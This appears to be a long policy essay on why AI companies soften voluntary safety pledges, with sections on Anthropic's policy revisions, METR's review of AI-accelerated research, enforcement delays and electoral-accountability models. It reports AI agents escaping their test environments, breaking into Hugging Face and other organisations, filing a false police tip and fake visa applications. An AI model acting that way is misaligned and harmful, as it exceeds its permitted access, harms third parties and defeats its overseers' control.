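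Anthropic's main reason for dropping the commitment was competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore acted because it expected to face this situation, not because a careless rival was already overtaking it.

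This is still evidence for the competition explanation, because in the two-firm example a firm does better by skipping the safety measure whatever its rival does. Anthropic would still pause if it were far ahead or if everyone else were careful, and both conditions also fit the explanation closely. But a single careless company near the front, in any country, would release Anthropic from both promises.

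When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it also said that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to prove that it was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends. US politics had also turned against regulation, so Anthropic had less hope that governments would bind its rivals. Anthropic added that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone, citing a report by the research organisation RAND which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

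The ambiguity is a real drafting problem, and it would exist even if Anthropic had no competitors. That nobody can build the strongest safeguards is a weaker reason for dropping the pause commitment, because the company originally promised to stop if the safeguards were not ready. The case for keeping that promise is clearest when the safeguards can't be built. The promise is "unworkable" only if the company has ruled out stopping, and competition is the main reason Anthropic gave for ruling it out.

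When its models were close to reaching the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's job, Anthropic replaced it with a higher one in Version 3.0. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, it had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the original threshold, but that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule this out with confidence. Reaching that threshold would have required a written case that the risks were acceptable. Anthropic had published a report on the risk of Opus 4.6 sabotaging its work by the time of the change, so it was not avoiding the subject.

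I would be a mistake to read the change as costless, since it damaged trust.

Williams and Freund report that some people now have less confidence in Anthropic's other commitments. The blogger thezvi went further in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that the company had broken promises on which people had based important decisions, and that the new policy was "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Still, losing trust is a mild penalty compared with losing a product launch, which helps explain why Anthropic could make the change without much harm to itself, though not why it wanted to.

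### Criticism and a partial defence

Williams and Freund worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing such a model would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps regulators' attention. Because a pause would have been costly, it would also have been a convincing signal of danger. They doubt that a Risk Report that admits to high risk but justifies a release would have the same effect.

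They also think Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on rivals, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals. If the obstacle is a collective-action problem, the company should also be pressing harder for regulation. The two-firm example supports this, because firms in a race none of them wants should welcome a law that binds them all.

Williams and Freund defend the new policy by comparing it with two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the pause commitment and honoured it, but by its own account it would then have been unable to do safety research at the frontier. It could also have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, but that would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. Williams and Freund prefer that Anthropic drop the commitment and explain why, and they already doubted that it would really pause. On that view, the new policy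 brought Anthropic's pledge closer to what the company would actually do but further from what the public wants, and the added honesty doesn't help people who want AI companies to slow down.

The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to find that a model was dangerous, because declaring that it had crossed a threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. A softer pledge should weaken that incentive.

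Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, tightening some commitments and loosening others. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In May it rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, which a model now meets only if it can replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to disclose when it has removed material from a public report. But it guarantees only 200 employees access to the complete report, which all staff with ordinary clearance could previously read. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of the information and its own growth, but the change leaves fewer people able to notice if the public version is misleading.

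Anthropic has met several of its non-binding goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October it completed an automated system for finding ways round its biological-weapons safeguards, almost three months early. It had set the goal in February with only "moderate confidence" of success. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, but it would have had little reason to do the work if it cared only about penalties.

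### A threshold met in November 2026

The new policy soon faced a test over its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Under the July wording, Anthropic reaches this threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate and automated research is plausibly a large part of the cause.

Outside reviewers had already found weaknesses in how the company assessed this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), on the first Risk Report, objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it by itself. In its August report, Anthropic put the speedup at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible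 that they had already crossed the threshold.

METR had read the private version of the August report. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated that the figures in that version implied a factor of 1.97. "Less than a factor of 2" was literally true, but a reader could hardly have guessed how close to 2 the figure was. METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

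The pledge's drafting is the best explanation for the late declaration, which does not look like simple concealment. Anthropic had invited METR in and given it the private figures, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July. The measurement is also very uncertain. In a separate assessment, METR estimated from benchmark scores that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Even an honest company would find it hard to apply a promise that depends on whether the true figure is above or below two, though that does not excuse leaving the 1.97 out of the public report.

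Competition explains the missing evidence better. Anthropic removed much of what METR had found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons may be sincere, and the second is a safety argument. But both support withholding the details, and the public has to take the company's word for how much it needed to remove.

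On 10 November Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The statement appeared in an amended filing for its public share sale, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors can sue a company that misleads them in such a filing, but nobody can sue over most omissions from a voluntary Risk Report. This difference would explain why Anthropic made its clearest statement in the filing. But METR had published its findings five days earlier, and McCandlish had already promised a fuller report, so the filing may not have been what prompted the statement.

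thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as thinking that Anthropic had already crossed the line. Under the policy in force until February, a similar degree of acceleration would have called for much stronger safeguards, and for a pause if they were not ready, unless Anthropic used its escape clause. Under the new policy, the company plans to keep central records of all critical AI development, use AI to search them for threats, test its models' alignment more systematically and publish its findings for outside review. It would have to consider a delay only in the two situations that depend on rivals. The rewriting of the policy thus made a practical difference within nine months.

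The softer policy may also have made it easier for Anthropic to declare that it had met a threshold. The company based that declaration on a forecast, and would have had much less reason to make it if doing so had required the company to stop.

METR's findings cover roughly the year to October 2026, and most of that year came before Anthropic promised in September to slow down. The findings therefore do not show that Anthropic broke that promise.

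### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Other companies had made their promises depend on rivals before Anthropic's rewrite. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and announce the change publicly, and it must remain more protective than the rival. These conditions make the clause stricter than Anthropic's escape clause, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers want OpenAI to stop its leaders from overruling the internal group that advises on safety.

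Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, included pausing development or release if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready. In the February 2025 version, the company added that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta promised in its own February 2025 framework to stop developing a model that posed a "critical" risk it could not reduce. The Future of Life Institute says Meta is one of the companies that later weakened their promises to pause, but credits its newer framework with describing the risks more fully.

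Competition is the obvious explanation for the clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, since both clauses refer to what rivals do. There is too little evidence on Meta to judge with confidence. Politics may also have played a part. The two clauses appeared within a few months of the Trump administration taking office and moving away from AI regulation, and Maxwell and colleagues' model of firms that pledge to forestall a law predicts that pledges will weaken once the threat of legislation has passed. Because all three companies faced the same rivals and the same government at the same time, comparing them cannot show whether competition or politics mattered more.

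Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as an excuse to lower their own commitments. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already taken their main step in that direction a year earlier.

### Pledges kept at a cost

Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards are the best example of a demanding promise that a company carried out. In May 2025 Anthropic applied them to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, although it could not establish that the model had crossed the relevant threshold for biological weapons. The safeguards include classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic says its safety policy pushed it to develop them, and that the cost to the company was reasonable.

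OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that the company had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but activated its stricter safeguards anyway. The week before, xAI had released Grok 4 without any safety information, and testers then found that it would give detailed instructions for making two nerve agents. OpenAI could plausibly have used its new clause on rivals in response, but it tightened its safeguards instead.

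These decisions count against a strong form of either explanation. Both companies chose caution when a test was ambiguous, although a careless rival was on the market and no outsider could have proved them wrong if they had chosen otherwise. However, the safeguards were affordable, and a biological attack traced to a chatbot would have ruined its maker. The cases show that companies will keep promises that require a moderate sacrifice, but not that a company would give up its competitive position.

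Anthropic also had a large lapse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's bioweapon classifiers were not running on conversations with its contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in its August Risk Report. The contractors were presumably easier to identify than members of the public, which would have reduced the danger. Competition is an unlikely cause, since running the classifiers on these conversations would hardly have delayed a product. Weak outside checks better explain how the lapse could last 11 months, because nobody outside the company could have noticed it.

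Companies sometimes show restraint they never promised. Anthropic removed references to cyber operations from its policy in version 3.0, yet in the first half of 2026 it limited access to Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that Amodei, replying to a critic who had listed the company's retreats, included the delay of Mythos in a list of its costly safety decisions. thezvi agrees that these decisions were expensive but thinks other considerations forced several of them. The delay was worth more to people exposed to cyberattacks than a promise would have been, although Anthropic remains free to decide differently next time.

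Amodei's list also included a clash with the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its model without restrictions, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. But the limits it defended were narrower than its earlier ones. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses and reversed those policies between 2024 and 2026. Rivalry for defence contracts may explain this, though a company without rivals would want the revenue too. An interviewer pressed Amodei on whether Anthropic's model had played a part in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded that he did not know how the military had used it, but maintained that the use did not breach the company's limits because a human made the final decision.

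## What has happened to AI companies after safety failures

If AI companies are punished rarely and late, there should be long gaps between their known failures and any penalty. In the most widely reported failures of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) left their test environments and entered other organisations' computer systems.

### Failures, disclosures and penalties

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July (Fortune, 2026), and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible. By 26 May, an OpenAI team had noticed models reaching the internet. The company later conceded that it could have responded earlier (Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*).

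Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs. It reported on 30 July that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026). The earliest incident happened in April, and Meta has disclosed a similar break-in, according to Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over ‘rogue’ AI agents*.

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed less severe incidents. One of its models had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder on 18 July. According to the State Department, another incident involved 20 visa applications on its public website, one in May and 19 in August, and officials processed none of them (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

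Dozens of private lawsuits allege that ChatGPT contributed to suicides, mental health crises or violence, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states sued on 14 October. No court has yet established the states' allegations.

In February a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken its own published safety framework, and with it a new California law, when it released the model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputes this and says the framework's wording was ambiguous (Nolan, 2026).

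| Failure or allegation | When it happened | Disclosure | First known formal step | Known penalty by 5 December 2026 | Time since disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face | July 2026, with early signs in May | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Subpoena from Alabama, late August | None | 20 weeks |
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations | From April 2026 | 30 July | Federal subpoena, 14 October | None | 18 weeks |
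| Anthropic's models submit false tip and visa applications | May to August 2026 | 9 October | White House demand for remedies, 9 October | None | 8 weeks |
| Alleged harm to ChatGPT users | Various dates | Private lawsuits | Florida lawsuit, June 2026 | None | About 6 months since Florida sued |
| Alleged breach of OpenAI's framework | February 2026 | 10 February, by a watchdog group | None | None | About 10 months |

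Officials reacted within weeks or months of learning about the test incidents, much sooner than the five years in the invented example of a firm deciding whether to keep a costly pledge. But they often learned of the incidents late. More than two months passed before Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable" in The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. Punishment is therefore delayed partly because investigations can't start while the company has not noticed the failure or has not told anyone.

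The alleged breach of a published framework is the only case in the table with no known official response. This is a single, disputed case, but it fits a pattern of officials responding more readily to harm and intrusions than to broken promises. A company that breaks a safety pledge without causing a visible accident may face only criticism.

### What American officials have done

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US consumer-protection law and can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which may include misleading the public about a product's safety. The agency had begun looking into AI companies before OpenAI's July disclosure, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*.

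On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the subpoenas ask for marketing materials and for documents on security incidents and safeguards. The agency also plans to make executives testify. It could use these documents to compare what a company told the public with what the company did, so a safety pledge could become evidence against the company that made it.

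The threat of a fine is limited because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice, only for breaking a specific rule or an order issued afterwards. According to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026), the agency has not said whether it has found any violation. It also questioned OpenAI about its security practices in 2023, with no known penalty. Its focus on consumers may also leave out third parties, such as people who rely on a hacked website.

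Eight states accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). They are seeking civil penalties, court orders, and the profits it made from young users who were harmed. They also want to restrict OpenAI's work on self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. OpenAI replied that it had introduced protections for different age groups and would continue to improve them.

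Meta's experience suggests that such cases can be expensive. In 2023, 42 attorneys general took part in litigation against the company, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Meta has since agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, Levy reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026). If the settlement resolved those claims, the penalty took up to three years to arrive. With an annual discount factor of 0.85, a firm would value an $18 billion penalty three years away at about $11 billion today, so that delay would not make it ignore the penalty.

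California has unusual power over OpenAI. When Attorney General Rob Bonta cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety. OpenAI cannot drop these commitments the way it could drop a voluntary pledge. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta has opened an investigation into the break-in. If he finds a breach of the agreement, his response will be a better test of legal enforcement than anything that comes of the White House Accord.

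On 9 October, ten days after the companies signed the Accord, the White House took a stricter position. Its AI task force announced that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm, and called this "not optional". Curi and colleagues point out that the statement did not specify how the government would enforce the demand or what penalty a company would face for not disclosing an incident.

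### The European Commission's questions

European Commission officials said at the end of July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October the Commission asked both companies for more details, including whether the break-ins had affected organisations in the EU. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations that month or in January.

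The EU's AI Act exempts some research, and the companies could argue that the exemption covers tests of unreleased models. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission might also slow or soften its response because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. Even if the formal investigations open on time, they will begin more than four months after the Commission first contacted the companies.

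### Customers, investors and staff

Customers and investors could punish a company faster than a court, but there is little public sign that they have done so over the test incidents. Share prices offer limited evidence because Anthropic was still preparing its public share sale in November, and one test incident would be hard to detect in the share price of a company as large as Meta. Anthropic lost a contract with the Pentagon after refusing to drop limits on military use, so in that case the customer punished the company for restraint.

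Insurers have moved more quickly. Faegre Drinker reports that by early August, Verisk, which drafts standard insurance policies, was considering exclusions for risks from AI agents. Businesses that use agents might then have to cover losses themselves, and could demand safer products or buy fewer of them. But an exclusion for all agents would hurt careful developers as much as careless ones. It would give companies a reason to protect the industry's reputation, but little reason to be safer than their rivals.

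Anthropic's staff have pressured the company publicly. Current and former employees posted warnings about AI's danger to humanity before Amodei called for slower development in September, according to TheWrap's *Rob Bonta*. The warnings were about AI in general rather than a particular broken promise, and Amodei may already have agreed with them.

OpenAI also chose to delay its newest model at the end of September over safety concerns. For a leading developer, a delayed release could easily cost more than a fine of a few million dollars. The delay is some evidence against the view that companies take care only when a penalty is likely, although OpenAI was already under investigation and had good reason to avoid another incident.

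### How new laws change the sums

When deciding whether to keep a pledge, a firm compares the cost of a precaution with how likely, how soon and how large the penalty it avoids would be. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on the most capable AI models, all built around safety frameworks and incident reports. These laws do more to reveal failures than to make them expensive for firms.

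California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework, so they can no longer avoid scrutiny by making no promises. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that a company can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or report, or makes a materially false statement about its compliance. Only the attorney general can sue over these violations, but employees can sue if the company retaliates against them for raising concerns.

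A $1 million penalty is probably enough to make a company file a report, which costs far less, but it is much too small to make the company pay for serious safety work. The firm in the earlier example saves $100 million a year by skipping a precaution. If it falsely claimed to have taken the precaution, a $1 million fine would take back only 1% of that saving, even if the fine were certain and immediate. The state would need to prove about a hundred violations a year to remove the gain.

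The chance of a penalty also depends on which incidents the law covers. According to Mission Local, a California official told a hearing in August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The Institute for Law & AI explains that three of the law's four kinds of incident did not apply, partly because the threshold for catastrophic harm is as high as a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

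California therefore learns least about near misses. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These are usually due every three months, though a company can propose another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The summaries contain the company's own judgement of its risks. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the law as a way to gather evidence for later policies, and think California needs better ways to check what companies report.

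OpenAI, which once opposed SB 53, now wants California to strengthen it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This fits the competition explanation, since the law also binds OpenAI's rivals. But stronger reporting rules would put little burden on OpenAI, and supporting them may help it avoid stricter regulation.

New York's RAISE Act mainly shortens the delay in reporting. From January 2027, large developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). But a company can only report incidents it has noticed, so faster reporting would not have helped much with Anthropic's break-ins from April, which the company found only when it searched its records in July.

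Illinois's SB 315 should raise the chance of detection because it requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Suppose victims could use audit records to prove neglect after 80% of failures instead of 50%, and within one year instead of five. The precaution in the example would then be worth $136 million a year to the firm instead of $44 million, and the firm would keep its pledge. But this result depends on the $20 billion the firm could lose in court. If the only penalty were $1 million, the precaution would be worth $6,800 a year even with the audits.

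The EU AI Act has much larger penalties. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, which could hurt a company more than the fine.

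Whether that is enough depends on what the Commission punishes. If it fined the company only after accidents, the precaution would save at most $15 million a year in expected fines, because skipping it causes an extra accident only one year in a hundred. If it fined poor risk management whether or not an accident followed, a 10% chance of the maximum fine after two years would cost the company about $108 million in expectation for each year of neglect, enough to make it take the precaution. With smaller fines or a lower chance of detection, the company would skip it, and companies cannot yet judge either from experience.

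### What an auditor can check, and who pays

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly judge a particular system. At the next level, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information and examine how the whole company manages risk. Only an audit at the highest level could rule out serious deception by the company, and the top two levels are not feasible yet.

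Auditors can still find lapses that the public cannot see. An auditor with access to Anthropic's systems might have noticed the 11-month lapse in its bioweapon filters. Establishing that a new model has no overlooked dangerous ability is harder. Audits also go out of date quickly because companies constantly change their models and software. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and want continuous monitoring alongside periodic audits. An annual audit like the one in Illinois would miss much of what happens between audits.

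The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows how a company can limit what outsiders see. OpenAI let three researchers from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigate at its offices. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms, gave them only a few days on site and restricted the inquiry to the week of the attack, although its agents had been escaping their limits for about two months. The researchers still produced a 91-page report with alarming new details. OpenAI's own report covered the whole period but in less depth.

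An auditor hired and paid by the company, as under the Accord, may also hesitate to criticise a client that can hire someone else next year. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard contracts stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also want a body to supervise the auditors, like the one that oversees auditors of company accounts in the United States. A government could go further by collecting a fee from all developers and choosing the auditors itself. The record of certification in the chemical industry suggests that even an independent auditor would change little if a bad report had no consequences.

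### Whether penalties would stop companies from disclosing failures

Much of what the public knows about these failures came from the companies. Anthropic searched 141,000 test runs and published embarrassing results that might otherwise have stayed hidden. Harsher penalties could make the next company search less thoroughly, just as large fines can discourage a firm from checking for its own pollution. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission before disclosing the failures publicly and may now face formal investigations, so other companies could conclude that disclosing failures is risky.

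OpenAI's disclosure is weaker support for this objection because Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and investigators might have traced it to OpenAI without the company's help. A company that expects its victim to disclose an incident has a reason to disclose it too, even when penalties are severe. The objection is strongest for incidents that only the company can see, including near misses inside its own systems.

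Lawmakers can reduce the conflict by penalising companies more for failing to report an incident than for the incident itself. The reporting fines in California and New York work this way, since a company that reports an incident on time avoids them. Another model is the US Environmental Protection Agency, which reduces fines for violations that companies report themselves. Lawmakers would also need to penalise companies that never look for incidents. These measures don't protect a company from the lawsuits that may follow a disclosure, and people who were harmed would reasonably object if they did.

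### Whether few penalties mean few serious failures

The lack of fines may be appropriate if the failures did little harm. Bonta is investigating the Hugging Face attack, which did no serious damage according to TheWrap's account of his remarks. Anthropic said the incidents it disclosed in October had "minimal real-world impact". Most of the cases are also less than a year old, and careful investigations take time, so it is too early to tell whether officials will punish these companies.

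However, low damage is a poor measure of how careful a company was. OpenAI missed warning signs for weeks before its agents attacked another company, and the agents might have done more harm if they had reached a hospital. The argument from low damage also doesn't apply to the lawsuits over ChatGPT, which allege deaths. If courts accept those claims, the absence of any known penalty so far will reflect slow enforcement rather than a lack of serious harm.

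## How far firms resemble elected politicians

An AI company that pledges to protect the public is like a candidate who promises to serve the voters. Both seek the trust of people who cannot watch them closely, and both may later gain by breaking their promises. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem in politicians for half a century. Their work can help show whether the gap between pledges and public wishes is peculiar to technology companies or tends to appear whenever someone makes promises to a large and inattentive public.

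### How elections discipline politicians

*The Control of Politicians* (Barro, 1973) assumes that officeholders serve themselves. In its model, an official earns "political income" by spending more public money than voters want, for example on contractors who then give the official campaign contributions or a future job. Voters set a limit on spending and re-elect the official only if spending stays within it. The official keeps to the limit if they would lose more by being voted out than they would gain by overspending now.

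Voters have to tolerate some overspending, because an official who could gain nothing extra by staying would take everything at once and accept defeat. If the official's salary matches what private work would pay, the least political income voters must allow is the most the official could take multiplied by 1 − D, where D is the value today of a dollar received one term from now. Suppose an official could take up to $100,000 a year and has a yearly discount factor of 0.85. Voters can hold the official to $15,000 a year if elections are annual, but they have to allow about $48,000 a year if elections are held every four years.

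An official in a final term does not face re-election, so they take the full $100,000 unless a party or pension scheme can punish misconduct later. An executive about to retire is in much the same position, as is a company that expects to drop out of the AI race.

Barro assumed that voters can see what the official did, whereas Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, assumed that they see only the results. Each term, the official learns how favourable conditions are (θ) and then chooses how much effort to make (a). Voters observe only the product, aθ, so they cannot tell how much of the result is due to effort and how much to conditions. They re-elect the official if the result reaches a standard, K.

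Suppose θ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and keeping the office is worth 10 units of effort to the official. Meeting the standard takes K/θ units of effort, so the official tries only if θ is at least K/10.

| Standard that voters set | Chance that the official meets it | Average result for voters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |

The best standard is high enough to require real effort from the official but not so high that the official gives up. If the office were worth only 6 units of effort to the official, the best standard would fall to 3 and the average result to 1.5, so voters have more control over officials who badly want to keep their jobs.

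The value of office, which this example treats as fixed, depends on how strict voters will be in later terms. Gieczewski and Li (2023) found in *Incumbent performance and electoral control: a comment* that Ferejohn had overlooked this. Voters do better if they start strict and become more lenient, because an official who expects an easier time later will work harder to be re-elected. In a case like the one above, where an ousted official never returns, the chance of re-election starts at 50% and rises towards about 68%. The best contract in Biais and colleagues' model of rare accidents also delays the agent's reward.

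In Ferejohn's model, candidates cannot bind themselves to their promises, so voters ignore what they say and judge them on their recent record. Barro likewise thought that campaign promises would matter if they were binding like legal contracts. This reasoning would suggest that the public should ignore AI companies' pledges and look only at their conduct, though a pledge can also tell people what standard to apply. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, students gave worse grades to players who had promised more than they contributed.

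In Ferejohn's model, voters also need to agree on a standard for judging the official. If each voter cares only about their own share of the benefits, the official can satisfy whichever majority asks for least. Voters outside that majority then lower their demands to get into it, and the bidding continues until the official gives nobody anything. Voters can avoid this by judging overall results, such as the national economy, instead of their own gains. The people affected by AI have no obvious measure of this kind. Some want a cheaper assistant and others want more testing, and a company can do well by pleasing the customers who demand the least safety.

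The voters' threat in this model is believable because all candidates are equally able, so voters lose nothing by dismissing one. But a customer who leaves the maker of the best AI system has to use a worse one. The threat is also weaker if defeat is temporary. Ferejohn found that voters have less control in a two-party system, where the losing party can expect to return before long. An AI executive who loses a post can often join a rival or start a new company, which makes dismissal less frightening than in an industry with few other openings.

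### Punishing bad conduct and choosing good people

In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, Fearon (1999) defines one party as accountable to another if it is obliged to act on the other's behalf and the other can reward or punish it. In this sense, chief executives are accountable to their boards, boards to shareholders, and politicians to their electorates. A safety pledge arguably creates an obligation to the public, but it gives the public no power to punish the firm.

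Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applies a similar test to six ways of governing AI. For a company to be accountable, its conduct must be observable, and a competent body must be able to demand an explanation and impose consequences. Rost rates the US regulation of AI medical devices as strong, since the regulator reviews devices before sale and can order recalls, and describes the voluntary commitments of leading AI developers as the weakest institutional design of the six. These are one person's ratings, but it is hard to dispute that the regulator can take a device off the market, while AI developers can withdraw their own commitments.

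Fearon also distinguishes between punishing poor performance and selecting good types of politician. A voter who wants to punish removes an official whose results were bad, while one who wants to select uses those results to help predict how each candidate will behave. These aims can conflict, because a voter who thinks the challenger would govern better has no reason to keep the incumbent as a reward for past effort. Incumbents who expect voters to think this way have less reason to make the effort.

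Selection matters for AI because it could protect the public even where punishment is weak. If customers, staff and investors could identify the companies whose leaders care about strangers, those companies would grow and the others would shrink. Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025), in *Replacement and Reputation*, analyse a model in which some politicians always make an effort and others shirk when they can. Good long-run results are always possible in the model. Where shirkers are hard to motivate, voters never fully discipline them, and good results come mainly from selecting politicians who always make an effort.

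Shirkers can hide by behaving well for a while. When bad governors who can serve two terms work hard in their first, voters get better government but find it harder to recognise them before the second. The Inter-American Development Bank's *How Do Elections Affect Policy Outcomes* separates these two effects and estimates that welfare would be 6.8% higher if every bad governor behaved well in the first term.

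A careless company can imitate a careful one far more easily than a bad governor can imitate a good one. The governor has to produce four years of decent results, while the company may only have to publish a similar pledge. Expensive safeguards that outsiders can test are better evidence than a pledge that a company is careful. A clean accident record is poor evidence, because careless companies will usually have one too.

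Elections do not always work as these models predict. *Linkages of Electoral Accountability* (Maloy, 2014) reviewed studies of whether the threat of losing office influences policy and found widely differing results. Politicians are therefore a demanding but imperfect standard for judging companies.

### Kept promises and disappointed majorities

Politicians keep more of their promises than most people think. In *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2017) examined over 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Sweden and Bulgaria. They selected pledges from the parties' published programmes that were specific enough to test, then checked whether they were fulfilled after the election. Many parties that entered government were highly likely to fulfil their pledges, while parties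 that stayed out were much less likely to see theirs fulfilled.

Parties were most likely to keep their promises when they governed alone, even without a majority in the legislature. In coalitions, the prime minister's party kept its promises more often than its partners did, and a pledge was more likely to be kept if another governing party had made a similar one. A company that writes its own safety framework resembles a party governing alone because it needs nobody's agreement to do what it promised, so it has fewer excuses than a junior coalition partner for breaking its promises.

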